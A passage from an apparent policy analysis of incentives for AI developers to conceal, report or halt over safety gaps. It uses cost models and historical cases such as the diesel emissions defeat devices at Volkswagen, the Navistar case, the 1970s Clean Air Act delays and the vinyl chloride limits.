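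Under the milder terms, the developer reports the gap because continuing openly costs less than continuing in secret, but it still doesn't halt. When discovery is more likely, the same offer can discourage a halt. If p were 0.5, concealment would cost $1.75 billion and halting $1.4 billion, so without the offer the company would halt. With the offer, it would report and continue for $800 million. To keep halting attractive, the regulator would have to charge more than $1.4 billion for permission to continue, or refuse permission when the danger is too great.

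The discount for reporting also has to be large if discovery is unlikely. If an offender faces a sanction s and has a probability p of being caught, Kaplow and Shavell calculate that reporting should reduce the sanction by s(1 − p), which is 70% of s when p is 0.3 and 95% when p is 0.05. They observed in 1994 that reductions were often modest in practice, even when offenders had a good chance of escaping punishment.

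They give other reasons why offenders may not report. Some underestimate the penalty or the chance of detection, some do not know that they have broken a rule, and some know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. The last reason is especially important for AI developers, which know far better than any regulator what their logs and test results would reveal. If a regulator bases its discount on the average chance of detection, it will hear mostly from companies whose violations were easier than average to detect.

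According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants at a workshop on AI risk modelling suggested using safe harbours to reveal risks early enough for someone to act. A safe harbour protects a company from some liability for what it discloses.

### Models that leave out concealment

Some formal models of AI regulation assume that everyone obeys the rules or leaves the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a company that creates a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. If the regulator sets a minimum safety level for the specialist alone, the creator can reduce its own investment because the specialist has to make up the difference.

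In one of the paper's examples, the finished product has a safety level of 0.50 without regulation, and a minimum of 0.49 lowers it to 0.49. If the companies split the revenue equally, the paper's formulas imply that the creator's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero and that the specialist loses nearly all its profit. If the regulator instead sets minimums for both companies, at 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the specialist, safety rises to 1 and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each would have liked the other to invest more, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so.

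Laufer and colleagues do not model concealment, but their results suggest that a specialist with almost no profit might be tempted by it. The creator may leave such a specialist more safety work than it can do, and the specialist then has to abandon the product or hide the shortfall.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is more optimistic about markets, finding that competition among the companies that build on a provider's model generally increases investment in safety. But it assumes that regulation is perfectly enforced (p = 1), so concealment can never be cheaper than halting. A company that hides a violation always pays the fine as well as the cost of the halt.

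### Costs that the formula leaves out

The basic formula omits the loss of customers and investors who leave when they learn that a developer has deceived them. If their departure cost the developer in the worked example another 5% of revenue, or $3.5 billion, the break-even chance would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. But honesty can damage a company's reputation too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to share stress-test results that show their safeguards are inadequate. If disclosure drives away customers, the regulator has to offer a larger discount to make disclosure worthwhile.

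The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but an executive who could lose a job or go to prison will see the choice differently from shareholders who would share the fine. Kaplow and Shavell find that threatening offenders with prison if they fail to report always strengthens a self-reporting scheme. In their basic model, no one goes to prison, because every offender reports. When they allow for mistaken inspections, however, the authority punishes only innocent people for false reports. This is a serious drawback where the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for a developer in Karnofsky's grey zone.

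Staff who object to concealment make discovery more likely. If 50 employees know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. With 100 employees, the chance is 63%. These figures are rough because colleagues influence one another, but a security failure known to a whole department is probably harder to hide than a test result known to three people.

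A developer may also have legal ways around a requirement. California allows it to rewrite its own framework, and *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) finds that clearer rules lead simulated firms to cluster just inside the legal limit. A company that can easily make its current practice lawful has little reason to risk concealing it.

Halting costs a developer more if its rivals keep going. Suppose half of the $1.4 billion would come from customers who switched to competitors during the halt. If every developer halted together, each would lose only $700 million, and the break-even chance would fall to 0.25. Rivals' reactions also matter when a developer weighs disclosure. The paper on internal deployments notes that competitors may start to race if a company reveals that it is putting more computing power into AI research.

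A developer may also hope that its engineers will close the gap before anyone discovers it. If they have an even chance of success, the expected cost of a later halt falls by half and the break-even chance rises to 0.5. But a halt after release may be more expensive than one before it, because customers have built the model into their own products. If halting after release cost twice as much as halting before it, and the engineers had no chance of closing the gap, the break-even chance would fall to 0.29.

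Finally, an unsafe model can harm the company that made it. Suppose carrying on creates a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $50 billion. The expected cost of concealment then rises by $500 million, to $1.55 billion when p is 0.3, and halting becomes cheaper. Reporting the gap and continuing would carry the same risk, but under the regulator's $800 million terms it would cost $1.3 billion in total, still slightly less than halting.

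## How diesel engine makers responded to US nitrogen oxide limits

US limits on diesel exhaust are a useful comparison because several companies faced them at about the same time and responded differently. Most truck engine makers complied by developing a new method. Mazda postponed its diesel car, Navistar asked its regulator for permission to keep selling engines that exceeded the limit, and Volkswagen used software to cheat on emissions tests.

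### The limits and the engineering trade-off

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases that contribute to smog and acid rain and harm the lungs. In the United States, a manufacturer can't sell a new car or truck engine until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that it meets emission standards. California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), issues its own certificates.

The EPA tightened the limits for cars and heavy trucks separately. Its Tier 2 standards for cars took full effect with the 2007 model year and limited a manufacturer's new cars to an average of 0.07 grams of NOx per mile. Its 2001 rule for heavy trucks required a 95% cut by 2010, to 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour of engine work. The D.C. Circuit (2013), a federal appeals court, noted that no technology could achieve that cut in 2001. The truck limit was therefore a technology-forcing rule, which a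 regulator deliberately sets beyond current methods to make firms develop new ones.

Diesel engines produce the most NOx when they burn fuel at high temperatures with plenty of oxygen, and these conditions also help them use fuel efficiently. Exhaust gas recirculation cools some of the exhaust and feeds it back into the cylinders, which lowers the combustion temperature and reduces NOx. But it also makes the engine produce more soot and tends to increase fuel use.

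Selective catalytic reduction treats the exhaust after it leaves the cylinders. The system sprays in a solution of urea and water, and a catalyst helps turn the NOx into nitrogen and water. Engineers can then tune the engine for efficiency, but the vehicle needs a costly catalyst and a tank of solution that someone has to refill. A heavy truck can accommodate this equipment more easily than a small, cheap car.

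### The 1998 settlements

US authorities had accused diesel engine makers of cheating long before these limits took effect. In October 1998, seven manufacturers with 95% of the US market for heavy diesel engines settled charges that they had installed defeat devices, which make an engine perform better in tests than in ordinary use. The seven were Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo.

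According to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the engines met the limits during the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times the permitted NOx on the highway. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, explained that the test simulated stop-and-go city driving, but the engines used a fuel-saving mode at highway speeds. The companies had allegedly sold 1.3 million of these engines, some as early as 1988. The EPA discovered the problem only in 1997, when it tested an engine from one of the makers.

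The companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties, or about $64 per engine. They also agreed to spend more than $850 million on cleaner engines, repairs and testing, and $109.5 million on other projects to reduce NOx, which brought the total to about $800 per engine. They had to meet the EPA's 2004 standards 15 months early and pass extra tests designed to catch new defeat devices.

The makers denied breaking the law. Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reported their claim that the EPA had known about the test problem. If the agency knew how the engines worked, the makers had exploited a weak test without hiding anything from their regulator. They settled before trial, so no court decided whether they were right.

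Car makers had faced similar accusations. General Motors settled in 1995 for $45 million over defeat devices in 500,000 Cadillacs, which emitted more carbon monoxide when the climate control was on. In June 1998, Honda settled for $267 million and Ford for $7.8 million.

### The makers that complied, and Mazda's delay

By 2010, most manufacturers of heavy diesel engines had met the new truck limit with selective catalytic reduction. These included Mack and Volvo, two of the companies that settled in 1998. The manufacturers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing the technology, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012). The rule had worked as the EPA intended, since companies used the nine years it allowed to find a way to meet a limit that wasn't feasible when it was set.

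In the car market, Mazda tried to avoid the cost and inconvenience of urea. It designed a diesel engine that compressed air less than usual, so that the fuel burned at a lower temperature and produced less NOx. In 2012, Mazda announced that it would sell this engine in the United States in 2013, in its Mazda6 saloon. It postponed the launch to spring 2014, and in January 2014 postponed it indefinitely, saying it needed more time to get the right balance of fuel economy and performance. When Mazda finally sold a diesel car in the United States, in 2019, it was a CX-5 with a urea system.

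Mazda's delays were in effect a halt. The company gave up years of diesel sales in the United States, but it could still sell petrol cars there.

### Navistar's bet on exhaust recirculation

Navistar, an Illinois truck maker, chose to meet the truck limit with exhaust recirculation alone. Much of the public information about this decision comes from a complaint that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, filed against Navistar's former chief executive, Daniel Ustian (SEC, 2016). Reuters reported that Ustian later settled without admitting or denying the charges, so the complaint's account of what he knew remains an allegation.

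According to the complaint, Navistar spent about $700 million on the technology between 2001 and 2012 and prepared no alternative. Ustian told a conference in 2009 that "Plan B is we're going to make Plan A work." When the limit took effect in 2010, Navistar's engines still emitted up to 0.50 grams. The company could legally keep selling them because it had earned emission credits from earlier engines that were cleaner than the law required. Each new engine above the limit used up some credits, and Navistar could not earn more until it had a cleaner engine.

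In late 2010, engineers told Ustian that a competitive engine meeting the limit would not be ready for production until at least the end of 2012. By autumn 2011, their estimate had slipped to autumn 2013, while the credits for Navistar's largest engines could run out as early as February 2012. Navistar told the EPA about the credit shortage. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the company warned that it would have to stop making its heaviest trucks and their engines for the American market unless it was allowed to pay penalties.

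Navistar also suggested changing the software in its existing engines so that they would pass by emitting 0.20 grams in the laboratory but more on the road. In effect, the company was asking the EPA to reinterpret the limit as applying only in the laboratory, and the EPA refused.

Navistar built an engine whose software followed low-emission instructions when the truck was stationary and switched to a different set as soon as it moved faster than 0.1 miles per hour, because the low-emission instructions badly reduced fuel economy and performance. Navistar explained this design to the EPA in December 2011 and applied for a certificate on 31 January 2012. The EPA replied that the feature might be a defeat device, since it would largely disable the emission controls during almost all ordinary use.

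On the day Navistar applied, the EPA issued an interim rule allowing it to pay nonconformance penalties. These are published fees that let a firm openly sell products that miss a standard, up to a set limit. The law requires the fee to remove any competitive disadvantage to companies that comply. The EPA set the fee at $1,919 per engine and limited emissions to 0.50 grams, two and a half times the standard. Navistar told analysts it expected to pay $25 million that financial year, which would cover about 13,000 engines at the full rate. It could use the penalties in only 40 states and needed its remaining credits for the other ten.

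Mack, Volvo and other competitors sued. In June 2012, the D.C. Circuit struck down the interim rule because the EPA had issued it without giving the public notice and a chance to comment. The EPA had argued that waiting would cause serious harm to Navistar, its employees, its customers and its suppliers. The court said Navistar's trouble came from its own choice of technology and that any company facing a standard it could not meet could make the same argument. The court did not decide whether Navistar would have qualified for penalties under a properly issued rule.

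The EPA issued a final rule that September with a higher penalty, which CCJ's *Court rules against EPA in Navistar engine case* put at up to $3,800 per engine. The court ruled against the EPA again in December 2013, because the agency had changed its test for allowing penalties without giving proper notice of the change. By then Navistar had changed its technology. The D.C. Circuit (2013) had noted in October that the certificates Navistar's competitors challenged in a separate case had expired at the end of the 2012 model year. Navistar therefore got some of the time it had asked for, even though its competitors won in court.

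Navistar had been more open with the EPA than with its investors, according to the SEC. In February 2011, it applied for a certificate for an engine that could run only in a laboratory. One of its specialists wrote that colleagues laughed when he asked whether anyone would ever drive a truck with it. The SEC alleged that Ustian wanted the application as a marketing tool. The following month, he told analysts that the engine was "on the shelf" and that it proved Navistar could meet the limit with all the performance features customers wanted.

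The SEC's *Navistar International and Former CEO Misled Investors About Advanced Technology Engine* (2016) gives other examples. In December 2011, four days after EPA staff said that Navistar's proposed engine did not appear to meet the requirements, the company stated in its annual report that it believed the engine did. In March 2012, after the EPA had raised serious concerns about Navistar's January application for certification, the company called the application a "milestone" and Ustian suggested that production could begin in June. Navistar withdrew the application in May and submitted another. On 5 June, the EPA wrote that it was unlikely to certify that engine either, but Navistar suggested in its next quarterly report that it knew of no concerns.

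In July 2012, Navistar announced that it would adopt selective catalytic reduction. Its share price fell sharply, and the board obtained CEO Ustian's resignation. In 2016, the company paid a $7.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's charges. A judgment announced in the SEC's *Former CEO of Navistar International Corporation Ordered to Pay $500,000* (2020) required Ustian to pay that amount, and a court later barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

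If the SEC's allegations are true, Navistar disclosed its shortfall to the EPA while concealing it from the public. It needed the EPA's help to keep selling engines, but it also needed customers and investors to believe the problem would soon be over.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's fraud is better documented, because the company pleaded guilty and accepted a detailed statement of facts in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. In 2006, its engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel engine for a major expansion of diesel sales in the United States. Their supervisors decided to cheat when they realised that the company could not design an engine that would both meet the Tier 2 limit and attract enough customers.

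Regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a standard pattern of speeds that the EPA publishes. Volkswagen's software checked for this pattern and ran the emission controls at full strength when it detected a test. Otherwise, it reduced their effectiveness, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times as much NOx as the law allowed.

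The idea came from software at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues that Audi's function existed purely to beat the test and that they could not use it in its current form in the American engine. That autumn, other engineers took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a November meeting, he told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught. His successor let the project proceed after another contentious meeting in October 2007.

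Some Volkswagen cars began to break down in about 2012. Engineers suspected that the software had left them in test mode on the road and that this put too much stress on the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document describing the software. The engineers then changed the program so that cars would start in road mode and switch only when they detected a test. To detect tests more reliably, they made the program check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody steers during a dynamometer test. Some employees objected again, but a supervisor approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen installed it in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update would improve the cars.

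Audi also cheated with a larger, 3.0-litre engine, even though it had a urea system. The software injected less urea in ordinary driving than in a test, so the car could have a smaller urea tank, which left more room in the boot, and travel further between services. Volkswagen and Audi thought American buyers would value both.

The plea agreement identifies by letter six supervisors who knew about the software, all below Volkswagen's management board. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced charges against six executives and employees in January 2017. US prosecutors later charged Martin Winterkorn, chief executive until 2015, who denied wrongdoing. The guilty plea establishes that senior engineers ran the fraud, but not how much the board knew.

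Tests by outside researchers began to expose the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads. The two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in official tests. The third car, a BMW with a urea system, stayed within the limit in most conditions, which suggested that a diesel car could comply outside the laboratory. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014.

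The researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission or access to its software, because anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust. The accidental training on reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI produced nothing that outsiders could measure in this way.

The road tests showed excess emissions but not their cause, so CARB and the EPA began asking Volkswagen for explanations. The company formed a task force, and its supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In April 2014, the task force briefed one supervisor on the fines Volkswagen might face for each car if regulators found out. For more than a year, employees offered regulators software and hardware repairs along with false explanations. In October 2014, for example, they told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems had caused the excess emissions.

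CARB also became suspicious of the 3.0-litre cars and refused to approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this on 24 March 2015, and CARB approved the cars the next day. Asking the company for an explanation was of little use while it controlled the evidence and was willing to lie.

Regulators had more success when they threatened not to certify Volkswagen's other 2016 diesels. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script that would have continued the deception at a meeting with CARB the next day. One employee defied the instructions and revealed at the meeting that the cars controlled emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September. The company still denied installing forbidden software in the 3.0-litre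 engines. Audi admitted part of the truth in November 2015 and more in 2016.

As Volkswagen prepared its admission, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. Several had taken a company lawyer's remarks as advice to delete them before an order to preserve evidence took effect. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files and reported the deletions to prosecutors.

Volkswagen and Audi had sold about 585,000 affected vehicles in the United States, including some under the Porsche brand. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The range for the criminal fine under federal sentencing guidelines was $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion, but prosecutors took about 20% off the lower figure because the company had cooperated. They also credited it for $11 billion that it had already agreed to pay to customers and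 to a fund for reducing NOx pollution.

Volkswagen had earlier settled with American car owners and environmental authorities for $15 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017). Together with the fine and penalties, that is about $33,000 per affected vehicle. The AP said such costs would have bankrupted many companies, but that Volkswagen had $33 billion in cash.

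### Why the companies chose differently

By 2010, all of these companies could technically meet the limit because selective catalytic reduction worked. The remaining obstacles were its cost, its inconvenience and the time needed to adopt it. These obstacles were larger for some companies because of their earlier technical choices. Navistar, for example, had spent years on exhaust recirculation and would have had to start again, while its competitors already had certified engines.

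Even so, a company can have the right technology and still cheat, as Audi did. Its larger cars already had urea systems, but complying would have required more solution, a bigger tank and more frequent refills. These changes look small beside Navistar's problem, but Audi's engineers also had to meet targets for boot space and service intervals.

The cost of halting does not explain the choices well either. Navistar could have lost its heavy truck business in the United States, whereas Volkswagen and Mazda could have continued selling petrol cars there. Yet Navistar described its engine's behaviour to the EPA in its application for a certificate, even though, judging only by potential losses, it was the company most likely to hide that behaviour.

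A better explanation may be that Navistar had less chance than Volkswagen of hiding excess emissions. The 1998 settlements required truck engine makers to pass extra tests, and by 2012 the EPA also checked truck engines against a limit that covered a wide range of driving conditions. The official tests for cars still used published speed patterns, which Volkswagen's software could recognise. Navistar could also offer the EPA a legal alternative, because the law allowed truck makers to pay penalties, whereas Volkswagen's supervisors knew that they could not get a certificate if they told the truth.

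Past penalties may have encouraged Volkswagen too. If it had expected to pay only $800 per vehicle, as truck engine makers paid in 1998, cheating would have been profitable whenever each sale earned more than that, even if discovery was certain. Volkswagen's actual American bill was $33,000 per car. If it had expected that bill and had earned, for example, $5,000 from each car it could not have sold honestly, cheating would have been profitable only if the chance of discovery was below about 15%. There is no public evidence that Volkswagen made this calculation in 2006, and the first briefing on fines described in the plea agreement took place in 2014.

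Company culture probably mattered, but in these cases its effect is difficult to separate from other factors. Employees at both Volkswagen and Navistar recognised the problem. Volkswagen's engineers objected several times over seven years, and their supervisors overruled them. Navistar's engineers also complained, and one vice president wanted them told to stop emailing each other about it. Several of the companies that settled in 1998 over alleged cheating later developed engines that met the 2010 limit, so a company's record did not determine its later behaviour.

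Volkswagen's software did not come to light quickly, even though multiple people knew about it. If 40 employees had known throughout the nine years from 2006 to 2015, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it every year, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one reported it. The actual number who knew in each year is not public. But the first disclosure to regulators described in the plea agreement came only after road tests and a year of questions, so this simple model probably overestimates how likely employees are to report.

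These cases are too few to establish which of these differences mattered most. The companies differed in their products, finances, managers and regulators, and no one can observe what Volkswagen would have done under the tests that truck makers faced. Any company that cheated without being caught would also appear in the record as a success for selective catalytic reduction.

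## Rules that force invention, and the extensions and exemptions that follow

The US limit on truck exhaust worked partly because it gave manufacturers nine years to find a method. Legislators who set a technology-forcing rule can't know whether anyone will find a method in time, so they usually provide some way to relax the rule. The terms for relaxing it affect how hard companies try to comply.

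### The 1970 limits on car exhaust

Until 1970, US regulators generally asked car makers for only what existing technology could deliver. In the 1950s, a lawyer for Los Angeles County advised that the county could not require emission controls on cars until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market", according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Manufacturers therefore had little reason to perfect one. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls.

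In the Clean Air Amendments of 1970, Congress required new cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than 1970 models. It required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, accepted that Congress was asking industries to do what seemed impossible at the time. Ford warned, in a statement quoted by Autocar, that parts of the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles after 1 January 1975".

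The act also let a manufacturer ask the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year. The agency had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days, and it could agree only if four conditions held. The delay had to be essential to the public interest, and the company had to have made every good-faith effort to meet the limits. The company also had to show that effective technology was not available in time, and the National Academy of Sciences, which was studying the question for Congress, must not have found otherwise.

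### The dispute over a one-year delay

Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972. EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus also subpoenaed eight other vehicle makers and several suppliers of emission controls, and obtained results from 500 test cars in all. Only one car had met the limits for both pollutants, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply.

Ruckelshaus refused the delay anyway. He predicted that the companies could comply by 1975 with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. His staff multiplied a car's emissions after 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor" to estimate its emissions at 50,000 miles. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the average factor was 0.8, which implied that the exhaust would get cleaner as the car aged, whereas the National Academy had used a factor of 2.5.

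This choice had a large effect on the result. The limit was 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, and a car emitting 0.51 grams at 4,000 miles could still pass at 50,000 with the EPA's factor, but it would have to start at 0.16 grams with the Academy's. The EPA's estimate for General Motors was even more speculative. None of the company's test cars had the converter the EPA preferred, so the staff took cars with no converter and calculated the effect of adding one.

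The four American applicants appealed. In February 1973, the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. The court divided the burden of proof according to who held the evidence. The companies had the test data, so they had to show that their cars did not comply, and they had done so. To reject their applications based on a prediction, the EPA had to show that its method was reliable. The judges had serious doubts about several of the method's assumptions, including the unexplained improvement with age.

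The court also compared the harm of wrongly granting a delay with the harm of wrongly refusing one. An unnecessary delay would add only modest pollution, because the 1974 limits had already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% compared with uncontrolled cars. Refusing a delay that the industry needed could severely damage jobs and the economy. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that a mistaken delay was the greater risk, because the agency probably could not take it back once companies had relied on it, whereas it could correct a mistaken refusal later by relaxing the limits.

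The judges replied that late relief would hurt whichever company had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the court expected cars with the new controls to perform worse than cars without them. If the EPA kept the limits until 1974 and then relaxed them to suit the slowest company, Ford would already have equipped its factories to build less attractive cars. Companies that expect late relief therefore have a reason not to be the first to adopt new controls.

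After two more weeks of hearings, Ruckelshaus granted the delay on 11 April 1973. Environmentalists had argued that Detroit would stall endlessly unless the EPA held it to the deadline, *Time* reported. Ruckelshaus tried to prevent this by setting interim limits. According to the text of his ruling in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), he could in effect require converters on all 1975 cars, on none, or on some.

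He chose to require them in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Ford and General Motors had told him that they could manage a limited introduction there, and he wanted to hold them to it. He worried mainly that fitting a new device to every car at once would cause shortages and faulty parts. A year of smaller-scale production would give each company experience before the full limits applied.

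| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 (nitrogen oxides, 1976) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

### What the car makers achieved

None of the new cars sold in 1974 had a catalytic converter. According to the National Research Council, more than 80% of 1975 models had one. A *Science* article from March 1975, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975), recalls that General Motors had called converters on its 1975 models "really out of the question" two years earlier. It now fitted them to 85% of its cars. (The company had been less absolute in its dealings with the EPA, since it had proposed a limited introduction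 in California.)

Converters even saved fuel, because they cleaned up the exhaust and so let engineers tune engines for efficiency again instead of detuning them to reduce pollution. The savings more than covered the cost of the device. So, at least at the interim limits, the court had been too pessimistic about performance when it criticised the EPA's optimistic forecast.

Lead in petrol ruins a catalytic converter, and car makers could not solve that problem themselves. The EPA helped by requiring fuel suppliers to make unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974.

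By March 1975, the manufacturers had won two postponements and wanted the existing limits frozen for another five years, although Honda claimed that its engine for small cars could already meet all the original limits. Stephen Miller, a former EPA official, said Detroit's carmakers had been promising since the 1950s that they would build a better engine if they had more time.

In 1977, Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1 gram. New cars first met the amended limits in 1981, according to *Milestones*, an EPA chronology. By then, 69% had a three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides, and most used a computer and an oxygen sensor to maintain the mix of air and fuel the catalyst needs.

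The industry met the hydrocarbon limit about five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late. It also took five extra years to meet a nitrogen oxide limit two and a half times as high as the original. The deadline still had a large effect. Progress had been slow while regulators asked only for available technology, and European governments waited to require new controls until those controls had succeeded in the American market.

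### One part per million of vinyl chloride

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) forced a quicker change in the plastics industry. Manufacturers make PVC from vinyl chloride, a gas. By early 1974, workers at plants run by the chemical company B.F. Goodrich were dying of a rare liver cancer. The industry already knew that the gas caused cancer in rats, but for six months it did not tell the federal institute that studies workplace hazards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975).

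In April 1974, OSHA issued an emergency order that cut the permitted exposure from 200 parts per million to 50. Four days later, a laboratory reported cancer in mice exposed to 50 parts per million. OSHA then set a permanent limit of 1 part per million, averaged over eight hours. Manufacturers argued that they could not meet this limit and that their staff would have to wear respirators all the time.

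Notes from a May 1974 industry meeting, *Vinyl Chloride Safety Association Meeting* (1974), show several companies' measurements and the limits they were willing to support. Hooker Chemical normally measured less than 10 parts per million but supported a limit of 25 to 30. Pantasote measured 0 to 25 on its operating floor and thought it would have trouble meeting an average of 25 with a ceiling of 40. Keysor-Century had no figures for average exposure.

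Hooker asked for a limit at least two and a half times its normal level. It may have wanted to avoid the cost of a stricter rule, but it also had an honest reason to want a margin, because its readings sometimes rose above 50. A regulator who saw only the requested limit could not have known how far below it the company normally stayed. But nothing in these figures suggests that any of the companies could reliably reach 1 part per million.

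The manufacturers sued and lost. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA*, the court rejected the claim that compliance was impossible and added that OSHA could require companies to improve existing technology or develop new methods. The court gave them three more months, until 1 April 1975. Most then met the limit within about two years. They sealed leaks, recovered gas they had let escape, and changed their reactors so workers had to open and clean them less often.

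The vinyl chloride rule succeeded without a long delay, but it covered only a few dozen plants, whose owners could copy one another's methods. OSHA may also have been unusually bold. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged that a main weakness of OSHA's analyses was their estimates of what leading-edge technology could do.

### Two mandates that outran the technology

Congress was less successful with cellulosic biofuel, which is made from wood, stalks and other inedible plant matter. A 2007 law required fuel companies to blend 500 million gallons of it into the national fuel supply in 2012 and 16 billion gallons in 2022. The law also required the EPA to lower each year's figure if it expected production to fall short. The agency cut the 2012 requirement to about 10 million gallons, and producers made roughly 20,000 gallons.

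A federal appeals court struck down that year's figure in January 2013, finding that the EPA had deliberately leaned towards an optimistic forecast to encourage the industry when the law called for a neutral one. The rule also put pressure on the wrong companies. Refiners had to buy the fuel, or credits in its place, but they did not make it and could do little to increase the supply.

By 2022, the EPA was requiring 630 million gallons, about 4% of the original target. Most of this was gas from landfills and similar sources, which counted toward the requirement only because the agency had begun classifying it as cellulosic fuel in 2014.

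California's 1990 quota for zero-emission vehicles turned out better in the end than the Clean Air Act, but its deadlines were missed by much more. The California Air Resources Board required zero-emission vehicles, in practice electric cars, to make up 2% of the largest manufacturers' sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In 1996, after expert advisers reported that suitable batteries would not be ready, the board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. In return, manufacturers promised to put a limited number of electric cars on the road as a demonstration. Later amendments let manufacturers meet much of the 2003 quota with hybrids and very clean petrol cars.

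About a quarter of new cars sold in California in 2023 produced no exhaust emissions. The quota may have kept some research going before then, but much of the improvement in batteries came from laptop and phone makers, which the quota did not regulate.

The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that companies can meet with methods not yet ready for wide commercial use but already "shown to be feasible on an experimental or pilot-demonstration basis". Feasibility at that stage does not alone separate the successes from the failures, because electric cars and small cellulosic plants also existed when lawmakers set their targets. The successes and failures differed in the work that remained. Car makers had to make converters durable and mass-produce them, and the device cost little compared with a car. Batteries and cellulosic fuel were far too expensive, and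 nobody knew when their costs would fall.

### Why companies may wait for relief

A regulator can have the legal power to close an industry and still be unable to use it. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the EPA's power to stop car production would "undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one in seven American jobs depended on the car industry. Muskie himself had expected Congress to step in before a shutdown. Economists call this a commitment problem. The regulator wants companies to believe it will enforce the rule whatever happens, but they can see that it would give way if they all failed. Dennis Yao's *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (1988) analysed the car makers' position with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do.

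A simple example shows how the expectation of relief can discourage research. Suppose an industry can spend $1 billion on research with an even chance of finding a method. If it succeeds, the regulator will require the method, which costs $5 billion to use. If no method exists at the deadline, the regulator closes the industry with probability q, at a cost of $20 billion, and otherwise grants relief.

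Doing no research has an expected cost of 20q billion dollars. Doing research has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20q, or 3.5 + 10q, billion dollars, so it is cheaper only when q is above 0.35. If the industry thinks there is a 10% chance of a shutdown (q = 0.1), it expects to lose $2 billion by doing nothing and $4.5 billion by doing the research. Part of the reason is that if the research succeeds, the industry can no longer claim that compliance is impossible.

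A smaller penalty can work better if companies expect the regulator to impose it. In the same example, an $8 billion penalty that is 90% likely to be imposed makes research slightly cheaper than doing nothing. The nonconformance penalties that Navistar sought for its truck engines are this kind of penalty, since a regulator can charge a fee without closing a factory.

Competition helps as well. If one company finds a method, the regulator can enforce the rule against the others without closing the whole industry, so each company has to worry that a rival will succeed. Companies can remove this worry by agreeing not to compete, as the Justice Department accused the car makers of doing in 1969.

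American railways openly took advantage of the commitment problem. After a collision in California killed 25 people in 2008, Congress required them to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals. The system automatically stops a train if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. The railways faced real obstacles, because they needed radio frequencies, federal approval for thousands of antennas, and equipment that would work on one another's tracks.

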